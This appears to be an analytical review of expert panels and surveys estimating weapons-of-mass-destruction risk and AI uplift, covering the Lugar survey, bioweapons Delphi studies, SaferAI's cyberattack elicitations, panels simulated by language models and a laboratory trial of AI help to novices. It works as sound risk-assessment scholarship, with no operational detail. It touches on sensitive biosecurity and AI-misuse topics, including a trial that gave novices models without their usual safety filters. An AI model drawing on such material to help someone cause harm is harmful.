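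The RAND estimates also show how easily a number can be reported with the wrong question. heise online describes the task as estimating how many bombs would irreparably damage the United States, rather than how many would cut munitions output by three-quarters. An estimate of 167 bombs might be sensible for only one of these questions.

### Senator Lugar's survey

Richard Lugar chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and wanted more attention for efforts to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He and his staff picked 132 experts and sent them 21 questions in a single round. Eighty-five replied, some after Lugar contacted them personally.

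Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reproduced the results and examined how Lugar's team ran the survey and how other people used it. Their report for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory includes these estimates of the chance of an attack:

| Type of attack | Within 5 years: median | Within 5 years: mean | Within 10 years: median | Within 10 years: mean |
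|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion anywhere in the world | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| "Dirty bomb" affecting a major part of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

On all four ten-year questions, the experts' estimates of the chance of an attack ranged from 0% to 100%. Booker and colleagues estimated the individual answers from the published charts and found that the type of weapon and the time period together explained only 8% of the variation. Most of the rest probably came from differences between the experts.

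None of the experts on the list could have specialised in every subject the survey covered, yet almost all of them answered almost every question. Booker and colleagues therefore conclude that many answers came from people without expertise in the subject. They mainly blame the organisers, who left people to choose between guessing and seeming uncooperative, but also blame the experts who guessed.

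Lugar's team chose people with a range of political views and careers, but they chose people they knew. A wider search might not have fixed another problem that critics raised. Carl Bialik argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that arms experts tend to overstate risks because a greater threat makes their expertise more valuable. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggested that people who already worry about national security are the most likely to become experts in it. If Bialik and Huemer are right, the whole panel tends to overstate risks, and a second round among the same people would not correct this.

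A second round could have helped clarify the wording. The survey left "major" and "numerous fatalities" undefined, so one expert might have had ten deaths in mind and another ten thousand. It also gave experts no way to show how uncertain they were about a probability. About 12% of the answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the neighbouring bands, and Booker and colleagues suspect that many experts wrote exactly 50%. People sometimes write 50% when they have no idea. A facilitator could have asked the experts whether they meant that or even odds, but the single-round survey averaged both kinds of answer together.

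### How the results travelled

Lugar's report gave the mean and median for each probability question but showed the spread of answers only in charts. The charts grouped every answer above 0% and below 10% into one bar, so readers could not distinguish an expert who put the risk at one in ten thousand from one who put it at one in eleven. A government might respond very differently to those two estimates.

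Lugar's report called a biological attack "slightly more likely" than a nuclear one within five years, because the mean estimates were 19.7% and 16.4%. Booker and colleagues say the difference is too small to support that claim. However, they had to treat the two means as if they came from separate samples, when mostly the same people answered both questions. Comparing each expert's own two answers would be a fairer test, but it would require the individual answers, which Lugar's staff archived but never published.

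The report also stated that the combined risk of an attack with any of these weapons was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten, without explaining how it got there. Booker and colleagues write that no combination of the means or medians produces those figures. In fact, there is one that comes close. If the four risks are independent and the medians are right, the chance of avoiding every kind of attack for five years is

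0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 0.52

which leaves a 48% chance of at least one. The same sum for ten years gives 67%. Lugar's staff may have done this and rounded up. Using the means instead would have given 61% and 80%, so even here the choice between mean and median moves the headline figure by more than ten points. The assumption of independence also matters, because the same terrorist group might try more than one kind of attack.

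The Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, then ran the headline "Next Decade Holds a 70 Percent Chance of a Nuclear Terrorist Act". The 70% covered all four kinds of weapon. The experts' mean estimate for a nuclear attack by anyone, including governments, was 29.2%.

Lugar had warned readers that the survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it between 2005 and mid-2023, and only 14 explicitly criticised its methods or results. Another 15 raised doubts but used the numbers anyway. Thirty-seven quoted a mean or median, and 14 mentioned how much the answers varied. Dan Diller, who helped organise the survey, told the researchers that his team had emphasised the percentages because they would attract the most press attention. He considered the written answers more informative.

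### Checking the Lugar forecasts

None of the attacks in the table had happened when Booker and colleagues published their analysis in 2024. They conclude that the experts predicted poorly, but the absence of attacks is weaker evidence of this than they suggest. An expert who put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 29.2% was also giving a 70.8% chance that none would happen.

All four forecasts together provide a somewhat stronger test. If the means were right and the risks were independent, the chance of ten years with no attack of any kind was about 20%. With the medians, it was about 33%. This is weak evidence that the estimates were too high, since an outcome with a one-in-five chance isn't unusual. Booker and colleagues made a similar calculation as an illustration. They treated the experts' answers as a starting belief and updated it on the absence of attacks, which lowered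 the ten-year nuclear figure only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

Lugar's questions about the spread of nuclear weapons are easier to check because the answer is a count. The median expert expected two more countries to have a working nuclear weapon within five years, and four within ten. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, and no other country had acquired a nuclear weapon by 2015. The median forecasts were too high by one country after five years and three after ten. If North Korea already had a working weapon at the time of the survey, the forecasts were too high by two and four.

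This supports Bialik and Huemer's suspicion that security experts overstate threats, though one forecast about a handful of countries can't establish it. A second round that showed the experts only the numbers might have moved those who were right away from the correct answer. The mean and median of the ten-year answers were both four, so an expert who had written 1 would have been under pressure to raise her answer.

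### The bioweapons Delphi of 2015

Unlike Lugar's experts, the 59 experts in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) took part in a Delphi. The paper appeared in *Science* when regulators were weighing the risks of legitimate biological research that someone might misuse. Boddie, Watson and colleagues argued that analysing those risks first requires judging how likely bioweapons are to threaten national security and how open legitimate research is to misuse. Because there was so little data on either, they relied on the collective judgement of experts.

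Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* reports that the experts considered, among other questions, who would be most likely to carry out a biological attack and with what agent, whether intelligence agencies could foresee one, and which experiments are appropriate for biodefence. Their opinions varied widely. Participants trained in biology often thought an attack less likely than the others did, and those over 50 thought it more likely than younger participants did.

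Differences in knowledge could explain either split. Biologists may know about practical difficulties that policy specialists underestimate. People over 50 in 2015 were adults when the Soviet Union collapsed, and some may have learned about its weapons programme through their work. But biologists also have an interest in avoiding restrictions on research, and older experts may give too much weight to the threats that shaped their careers. The two splits may also overlap, if the biologists on the panel were younger than the rest.

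When professions disagree this consistently, the group's average depends heavily on whom the organisers invite. Suppose every biologist on a 59-person panel puts the chance of an attack at 10% and everyone else puts it at 30%. The mean is about 23% with 20 biologists and about 16% with 40, even though each profession's estimate is the same in both cases. The organisers could not learn which mix was right by running more rounds. The 2015 panel's results are therefore more useful broken down by profession than as a single average.

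Some of the disagreement may not have been about facts. Whether an experiment is appropriate depends partly on how much risk a person will accept for better defences, so experts who share all their evidence can still disagree. The same team met this problem again in *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government* (Watson, Watson and colleagues, 2017), a Delphi study on research that examines potential biological threats in order to defend against them. Its findings supported doing such research at the federal level, with continued oversight. But the researchers called for more discussion of the "red line" beyond which an experiment should not go ahead, and of when scientists have studied a topic enough.

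### What agreement and disagreement say about accuracy

These panels differed in too many ways to show that nuclear questions produce agreement and biological ones don't. RAND gave seven people, mostly economists, data for estimating a single quantity. The bioweapons study had 59 people from varied backgrounds and covered motives, intelligence and research policy. A panelist who learns that a few factories make most of a country's munitions has a clear reason to change her estimate of the bombs needed. She has much less reason to change her view of terrorists if she learns only that her colleagues are more worried about them than she is.

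When two experts give different estimates, at least one of them must be wrong by at least half the gap, whereas identical estimates imply no minimum error. If one expert answers 167 bombs and another 367, at least one is wrong by 100 or more. The experts in Lugar's survey predicted anywhere from 0 to 20 new nuclear states within ten years, so at least one of them had to be wrong by ten or more.

This reasoning is weaker when experts estimate the chance of a single event. Suppose one expert has seen intelligence about a terrorist group and gives a 60% chance of an attack, while another has not and gives 10%. Both may be judging their own evidence well. They would have less reason to disagree so widely after sharing what they know, but the first expert may not be allowed to share secret intelligence.

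The lasting disagreement in 2015 is modest evidence that the experts weren't simply copying each other, but not that they were learning. They may have had no new evidence to learn from, read the questions differently, or defended the views of their profession. Organisers would need each person's answers and reasons from every round to tell these explanations apart.

Lugar's survey leaves even more questions unanswered because it had only one round. Some of the gap between answers of 0% and 100% may have been real disagreement about terrorists, and some might have disappeared if the experts had agreed on what "major" meant. Booker and colleagues recommend several independent studies in future, arguing that differences between their results would prompt further thought. This would help expose problems with one team's wording or choice of experts, but not a mistake shared by the whole field,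 since each panel would recruit from that field.

Booker and colleagues also doubt that experts should estimate the probability of these attacks at all. They would rather ask what the most likely path to nuclear war is, or whether deterrence is strong enough, because they think the answers would be more informative than guessed percentages. Reasons are easier to examine than numbers, but an official dividing a budget between nuclear and biological defence still needs some idea of how likely each attack is. If the experts don't provide an estimate, the official will have to make one, probably without writing it down where anyone can check it.

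## Expert panels and surveys on uplift from AI

There appears to be no published Delphi or IDEA study of how much AI would help a state weapons programme, and none with a panel of former weapons scientists. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, has done the closest work, two IDEA studies on cyberattacks. Its researchers think their method would also suit chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Much of the evidence on biological weapons comes from surveys and models in which experts have little or no chance to respond to each other.

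The cyberattack studies are still worth a close look because SaferAI published individual responses from both rounds of one of them, which let readers see who changed their answers and in which direction.

### Two groups and five puzzles

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a gang of cybercriminals would be to create and deploy malware successfully with a language model's help. Each question specified the model's ability by naming the hardest task it could solve. The study used five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that lists how long the fastest human team took on each. Those times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours for the five tasks.

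The experts also received a baseline from a separate study, in which professional forecasters had estimated that the gang would succeed 25% of the time without AI.

Because the questions are tied to a test, anyone can use a new AI system's Cybench score to look up the panel's estimate without consulting the experts again, which is useful given how quickly the systems change. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the puzzles in May 2024, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from the end of 2025, reports 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

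Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts to a two-hour online workshop. Nine came, and two of those left halfway through. The organisers split the attendees into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation and including people from the public and private sectors in each group. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read about it and write down a probability, five minutes to discuss their group's answers, and two and a half minutes to answer again.

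The organisers later removed two people's answers because follow-up conversations confirmed that both had misread the question. Clearing up misreadings seemed to be one of IDEA's main benefits in the reef study, but here two of the seven people who answered every question kept their misreading through five discussions, probably because the discussions were so short.

At least one odd answer was corrected. On the easiest puzzle, a participant who later left early answered 75% when everyone else answered 35% or below, then lowered the answer to 30% after the discussion. That change accounts for almost all of the drop in the average of the seven published answers, from 35% to 28%.

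Five complete sets of answers remain, three from Group A and two from Group B. Their averages, in per cent, are:

| Fastest human time on the puzzle | Group A, first | Group A, second | Group B, first | Group B, second | Gap, first | Gap, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30.7 | 28.0 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| 42 minutes | 44.0 | 41.7 | 28.5 | 27.5 | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
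| 4 hours 4 minutes | 51.7 | 58.3 | 33.5 | 33.0 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70.0 | 71.7 | 37.5 | 38.0 | 32.5 | 33.7 |

Discussion never moved the five experts' average estimate by more than four points. On the fourth puzzle, Group A's answers went from 40%, 55% and 60% to 55%, 60% and 60%, while Group B's went from 32% and 35% to 33% and 33%. The experts within each group now nearly agreed, but the gap between the two groups' averages had grown from 18 points to 25. An organiser who had run only Group A would have reported broad agreement on 58%, and one who had run only Group B would have reported complete agreement on 33%.

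In Group A, the two experts who changed their answers both moved toward the expert who had said 60% and kept that answer. That expert had written that the puzzle looked very impressive "even if I personally don't understand exactly what's going on at every stage", but had also argued that a model able to do this would be much better than the typical attacker. The published answers don't show whether this argument convinced the other two or they followed a confident colleague.

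The groups interpreted the puzzles differently. Group A reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware work is messy and full of connected problems, so skill at isolated puzzles is weak evidence of skill at it. Group B also thought that few criminals know how to use a model well. Both views are reasonable. The obvious next step was a third round in which each group read the other's argument, but the workshop ended without one.

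The separate discussions may explain some of the gap between the groups, but not necessarily all of it. The groups began about 5 points apart and were over 30 apart by the last puzzle, and the later "first" answers were probably no longer independent. One Group B expert wrote beside the last puzzle that the discussion had been a reason to focus more on whether the puzzle resembled a real network and less on how hard it was. But harder puzzles also leave more room for disagreement, and the split may partly be luck. Even if the discussions had no effect, dividing the five experts at random would put the two with the lowest answers together in the group of two one time in ten.

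The combined result does not represent any participant's opinion well. Murray and colleagues report that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise the gang's chance of success to between 40% and 65%. On the hardest puzzle in the study, the five final answers were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, all outside that range. The two groups' separate estimates, which Murray and colleagues also published, are more informative.

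Some participants also complained that they felt they ought to raise their estimate with each puzzle, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. A random order would have removed that pressure but made it harder for experts to keep their answers consistent.

### Nine experts and a ransomware gang

SaferAI's second study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, gave participants far more time. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study was about a gang of about ten people that locks small companies' data and demands a ransom. The experts worked in their own time, with an online workshop between the two rounds.

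The drawback was the workload. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, and the second round doubled that. To limit the work, the team skipped any step at which the gang already had at least an 85% chance of success, since AI could hardly improve on that. The workload may still have lowered the quality of the written reasons. *Scalable Delphi*, which reanalyses the experts' answers, reports that they left 13% of the spaces for reasons blank. Those they did write averaged 234 characters, or roughly 40 words.

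The experts' answers moved closer together between rounds, and the measure of disagreement in *Scalable Delphi* fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55. Yet fewer than 1% of the reasons they gave over both rounds mentioned the panel's average or its feedback, though the exact share is uncertain because a language model did the labelling. *Scalable Delphi* takes this as a sign that the experts moved toward the average without saying so. They may not have noticed they were doing it, or may have preferred not to write "most people were lower". But the data would also fit if arguments in the workshop had changed their minds.

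Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. Part of the reason is that a probability can't go above 100%, so two experts who both expect a large effect must give fairly similar estimates, but one could expect twice as many gangs and another ten times as many. Months saved by a weapons programme would fall in between, because the programme's total length sets a limit, though usually a high one.

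SaferAI's team also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, the team correlated the width of the ranges with the distance between the best guesses and the group average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. The team considers wider ranges the rational response to disagreement, at least among people who have the same information.

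But panels exist because people have different information. The expert who answered 24 months on the invented uplift panel might have a good reason for giving a narrow range far from everyone else's, but she would still score badly. The team says that all the experts might be far from the true value, and it uses the score only to describe the panel. An organiser who used it to choose or weight experts would reward them for deferring to the group.

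Two answers were odd in other ways. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, which would mean that AI hinders the gang. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. Either answer could be a mistake or a considered opinion, and the analyst could only know which from a written reason.

Every uplift estimate starts from the baseline, so the baseline needed its own check. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe falsifying three of twelve probabilities and sending all twelve, with the reasoning behind them, to an expert reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three false ones. More panels could copy this clever test, but it involved one person, and a planted error is probably easier to spot than a mistake that most of the field believes.

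### Panels made of language models

Human experts estimated the uplift for only one of the December study's nine attack scenarios, the ransomware gang. For the other eight, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented security specialists, and a human expert then checked the results for implausible values. The team had tried a second round but dropped it because it didn't noticeably improve the estimates, so this was closer to a survey than a Delphi.

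To test the simulation's reliability, the researchers also ran it on the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70%. These gaps compound when the model multiplies the number of gangs by the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. In some cases, the human experts' figures implied an increase in total harm more than ten times as large as the simulation's figures did.

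*Scalable Delphi* repeated the same scenario with two other models and a full second round. For an AI system that can solve the hardest tasks, the medians after the second round were:

| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attacks attempted per gang each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| The two multiplied together | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

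The human medians imply six times as many attempted attacks as the baseline, GPT-5.1's imply about four times as many, and Opus 4.1's nearly 80 times as many. Sonnet 4.5's estimates of quantities were lower than the experts' and Opus 4.1's were far higher, although the same company made both models. The two studies gave different instructions, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, a government that had only a simulated panel would not know whether its estimates were higher or lower than those of experts.

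The written reasons didn't help to explain the difference. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 mentioned the same obstacles to growth, such as law enforcement and a limited supply of victims, about equally often, but gave very different numbers. Human panels could have the same problem, because two experts can agree on every argument and still disagree widely about how much weight to give each one.

In the first round, answers to a typical question differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas running on the same model, and by 4.8 points when the same persona ran on different models. After feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. The five simulated experts on a panel soon agreed with each other while still sharing the error from their underlying model. *Scalable Delphi* therefore recommends judging uncertainty by the first-round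 spread and by comparing different models, rather than by how closely the final answers agree.

The personas may not matter much. Replacing the five specialists with five copies of a general superforecaster changed the estimates for the malware questions by only 2 or 3 points on average.

### A simulated panel that talked itself out of the right reading

Simulated panels are useful for studying herding because they leave a record of why each member changed its answer. One question in the ransomware scenario was about the average ransom. The briefing sheet listed an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay, and a 30% chance that a victim pays. The first figure was meant to be the starting point, and the human experts used it. Their first-round median was $550,000 for the least capable AI system and rose to $750,000 for the most capable.

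Four of the five Opus 4.1 personas multiplied the two numbers instead and started from about $165,000. The fifth read the question as intended and answered $575,000. The personas then received feedback that the panel's average was $254,000 and that one expert was notably higher. The fifth persona cut its answer to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward."

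The panel converged because the only persona whose answer fitted the question changed it, although no new fact or argument about ransoms had come up. On the GPT-5.1 panel, four of five personas made the same mistake. The fifth identified that the others were probably confusing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment, and it kept its answer. Both panels received a summary of numbers and arguments as feedback, so a Delphi summary can lead to either result, depending on whether the outlier examines why the others disagree.

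When the researchers made the wording explicit, all ten personas' first estimates were within 6% of $550,000. A full run of the ransomware scenario with GPT-5.1 took about 11 minutes and cost about $11, whereas the human study had taken weeks or months. An organiser could therefore test a draft questionnaire on a simulated panel to find ambiguous questions before real experts see it.

### What the tests of simulated panels can show

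Nobody can check uplift estimates against the truth, whether they come from a simulated panel or a human one. *Scalable Delphi* therefore tests the models on a related task with known answers. The models saw various AI systems' scores on three sets of cybersecurity problems and estimated the hidden score of another system. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems' scores.

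The models' estimates became close to useless when the researchers hid the AI systems' names, so the models were drawing on knowledge about particular systems. They also did more than recall published results, because their errors were about three to four times as large when the researchers asked them to recall Cybench scores with no other information.

This is good evidence that language models can place an AI system sensibly among others they have information about, but much weaker evidence about uplift. Groups A and B both knew exactly which puzzle the imagined model could solve, yet disagreed about how much that ability would help a criminal. The scoring test did not cover that judgment. It also used a single round of answers, so it can't show whether feedback improves a simulated panel.

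Two of the detailed results are less reassuring. The models' plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of problems. On one set, the largest error came when the hidden system was better than every system the models had seen, as is the case in most questions about uplift from future AI.

The other main test is agreement with human experts. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1 was on average 5 points from Group A and Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points away, but the two human groups were 16.6 points from each other. SaferAI's simulated experts had earlier matched one of the two groups, apparently the more cautious Group B. A simulated panel has a good chance of resembling one of two groups that differ this much, so a match is weak evidence that its estimates are right.

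*Scalable Delphi* also repeated a study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both simulated panels gave about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. Adding observations made since the original study lowered GPT-5.1's estimates by 11% to 28%. Updating an old estimate this way is useful, although the researchers don't claim the change was the right size.

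### A simulated answer about a state

SaferAI left some scenarios to the simulated experts, including the one closest to a state weapons programme, in which the top cyber unit of a leading country steals missile and aircraft designs from a defence company. The estimates implied that current AI would not improve the unit's chance of success and would reduce the number of attacks. They also implied that an AI system able to solve every test task would change the chance of success about as little as current AI does.

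This might be correct, since such a unit already has excellent people and tools. It might equally reflect how little information the model has about secret operations. No human panel answered the same questions, and the December report advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

Measuring AI's benefit by the chance of success may also hide some of it, since that measure doesn't capture savings in time, money or staff. Murray and colleagues chose probabilities because they apply to many kinds of risk and are easier to combine, whereas cost mixes time, money and knowledge. They contrast their method with that of Rodriguez and colleagues, who asked experts which steps of an attack take at least a tenth of the total resources, then measured how much AI cuts the cost of those steps. The cost-based approach looks more promising for a state weapons programme.

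### Scored plans, ranked risks and surveys

RAND used expert judgement differently in its 2024 red-team study. Teams planned biological attacks on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Experts then scored how workable the plans were, using a form of Delphi to deal with disagreements. There was no statistically significant difference between the scores of the two sets of plans.

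This design requires much less of the experts than an uplift panel does. They judge a written plan, and uplift is measured by comparing teams, so nobody has to imagine the baseline. However, a good plan doesn't show that a team could carry it out. The models also date from 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, and later trials have observed people doing laboratory work instead.

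*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Delphi study with 272 experts, covers weapons among a much wider range of AI risks. A panel like this can help a government decide which risks to worry about first. It can't replace an uplift estimate, since an expert may rate weapons as a serious risk because an attack would be terrible, while believing AI makes one only slightly more likely.

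The best-known figures on biological risk come from a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reached certain capabilities. If the risk stayed the same every year, that increase would raise the chance of at least one such epidemic over ten years from 3% to 14%.

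AI systems had already reached one of those capabilities, so the survey is hard to interpret. An expert who learns this could raise her estimate of today's risk to the estimate she gave for that scenario. Or she could decide that the capability matters less than she had thought, since it arrived without an obvious change in the world. A second round that began by telling the experts about it would have shown which response they found more sensible. Quoting 1.5% as the current risk assumes they would have chosen the first.

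Luca Righetti's 2025 model, as Murray and colleagues describe it, assumes that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza. It then estimates how much this would increase the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. A trial could in principle measure the increase in undergraduates' ability, so experts wouldn't need to argue about what a score on a set of puzzles means. They would still have to judge how many people would attempt such an attack and what else could stop them.

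A model by one author can be clearer than a panel's estimates because its steps all fit together. Outside reviewers can object to a step they think is wrong. But reviewers who see a finished model may anchor on its numbers, a risk that SaferAI's team also acknowledges for its baselines. Asking reviewers for their own estimates before they see the author's would be an easy way to reduce this risk.

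### Moving the method to weapons programmes

SaferAI breaks an attack into steps and asks experts about each one. According to Murray and colleagues, smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test of AI systems, but experts who answer about a narrow step may each picture a different way of doing it. The combined answer may then describe an attack that nobody had in mind. Broader questions avoid this because experts can take account of routes that the organisers never listed.

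Cybersecurity researchers have public catalogues of how attackers work. There is no equivalent for secret weapons programmes, so even a very detailed model of one could easily leave out the most important step. A panel might do better to start with a few broad stages and ask the veterans which ones need more detailed questions.

A weapons study would also need a replacement for Cybench. Even in the ransomware study, the team had no suitable test for some skills, such as tricking employees, and had to assume that success at hacking puzzles was a fair guide. For a weapons programme, the gap between a published test and the actual work would often be wider, particularly for production problems that depend on equipment and experience. Experts would then spend most of their effort on the step that divided Groups A and B.

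For cyberattacks, it may at least be possible to find out who was right. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before trials of AI-assisted hacking and compare them with the results. One of their models also predicts that once AI systems can solve a harder set of tasks, ransomware attacks per gang will rise, and the rise should be large enough for security companies to notice. If it doesn't happen, the estimates need revising.

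## Uplift forecasts checked against a laboratory trial

Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before hacking trials and compare them with the results. The Forecasting Research Institute has already done this once in biology. In 2025 it asked 77 people to predict how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory trial whose results were not yet available. Three months later, 65 of them learned the result, saw each other's forecasts and answered again. This seems to be the only time anyone has compared a panel's forecasts of AI uplift with what people did in a laboratory.

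### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups received goals and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to work out the rest themselves.

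The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks, which together represented the laboratory work of making a virus. In the internet group, 5 of 76 people did so (6.6%), compared with 4 of 77 (5.2%) in the AI group. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, but with so few successes its confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the beginners' chances by three-quarters or more than doubled them.

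The AI group did somewhat better on smaller steps. In the easiest core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and those in the AI group finished about six days sooner. In each of the other two core tasks, fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

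### What the forecasters expected

The panel consisted of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the panel's median forecasts of how many people would complete all three core tasks. The table also includes the rates that the trial's designers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

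| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' median forecast fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The last two columns compare medians, so they only approximate what a typical forecaster expected AI to add.

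Most forecasters overestimated both groups' success rates, but the error is much more certain for the group with AI. If the true success rate without AI were 12%, a group of 76 would still have five or fewer successes about 9% of the time, so the panel's median for the internet group may have been right. If the true rate with AI were 27%, a group of 77 would have four or fewer successes about once in a million tries. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, this would happen only about once in 300 tries.

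The size of the panel's error on uplift depends on the measure. Its medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, which is outside the trial's range of roughly 10 points worse to 7 points better. The same medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval for that ratio (upper limit 2.62). The virologists' forecasts of success with and without AI were the least accurate, but they imply the smallest ratio of any group in the table, almost the same as Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. The virologists' main mistake was to badly overestimate how often beginners would succeed, with or without AI.

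Parry and colleagues say the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst, but the evidence for this ranking is weak. If the virologists held the same views as everyone else, chance alone would produce a gap as large as theirs about 7% of the time for the AI group and 18% of the time for the internet group. For the gap between the superforecasters and all the other experts, the figures are 24% and 73%. When Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasters, the groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples. They call the order robust, which seems too strong if it changed in nearly a quarter of them.

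The superforecasters may also have had an advantage from knowing that trials often find smaller effects than expected. Hong and colleagues cite research in which forecasters tended to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science trials. A forecaster who knows about this tendency can lower her estimate without knowing any biology. This would help her less with a state weapons programme, because there is no record of similar trials to go by.

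### A mistake the designers made too

The designers' assumptions were even further from the result than the panel's medians. If the assumed rates had been right, about 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The designers' error, which the forecasters shared, made the trial a weaker test of the forecasts.

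Dropouts explain little of the gap between the forecasts and the trial's results. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and the success rates would have come near the forecasts only if most of them had succeeded. If the trial had excluded them, the success rates would have been at most about 8% without AI and 6% with it.

Hong and colleagues think the tasks may have been harder for beginners than expert consultation and pilot runs had suggested. But beginners did much better than expected on the easiest core task, even though it depends on skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. A single forecast for all three tasks hides such differences. For example, a forecaster who gave each task a 65% chance of success and multiplied the three would get 27%, but 65% would have been nearly right for one task and far too high for the other two.

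The forecasters couldn't revise their answers before they learned the result, so the trial can't show whether a second round would have made their forecasts more accurate. Showing them the medians probably wouldn't have helped, because the AI group's actual success rate was below the median of every group of forecasters. The typical superforecaster, at 16%, would have had to raise her forecast to move toward the panel's 27%. An explanation from someone who had taught these techniques and knew where beginners get stuck might have lowered everyone's forecast.

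### Answering again with the result in hand

The forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The middle half of their first answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

Of the 65 people who came back, 26 lowered this forecast, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. Only 40% lowered it, although Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters revised down slightly. Among those who changed their forecast, the downward shift was fairly clear. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 9 would occur about once in 170 times.

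The fall in the median from 0.3% to 0.2% is a less secure finding. In their main text, Parry and colleagues give 0.3% as the first median for all 77 forecasters, but in a footnote they give it as the median for the 65 who came back, and 0.2% as the median for all 77. If the footnote is right, leaving out the 12 people who didn't return changes the median as much as the trial's result did.

Part of the revision looks like learning from the trial. If forecasters had simply moved toward the panel's median, the median would have stayed where it was. If they had moved toward the mean, the median would probably have risen, because a few high forecasts pull the mean upward. Forecasters also lowered their estimates of whether a beginner could complete a full virus procedure notably more than their outbreak forecasts, as would be expected if they were responding to the evidence, since the trial bears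 much more directly on a beginner's ability than on outbreaks.

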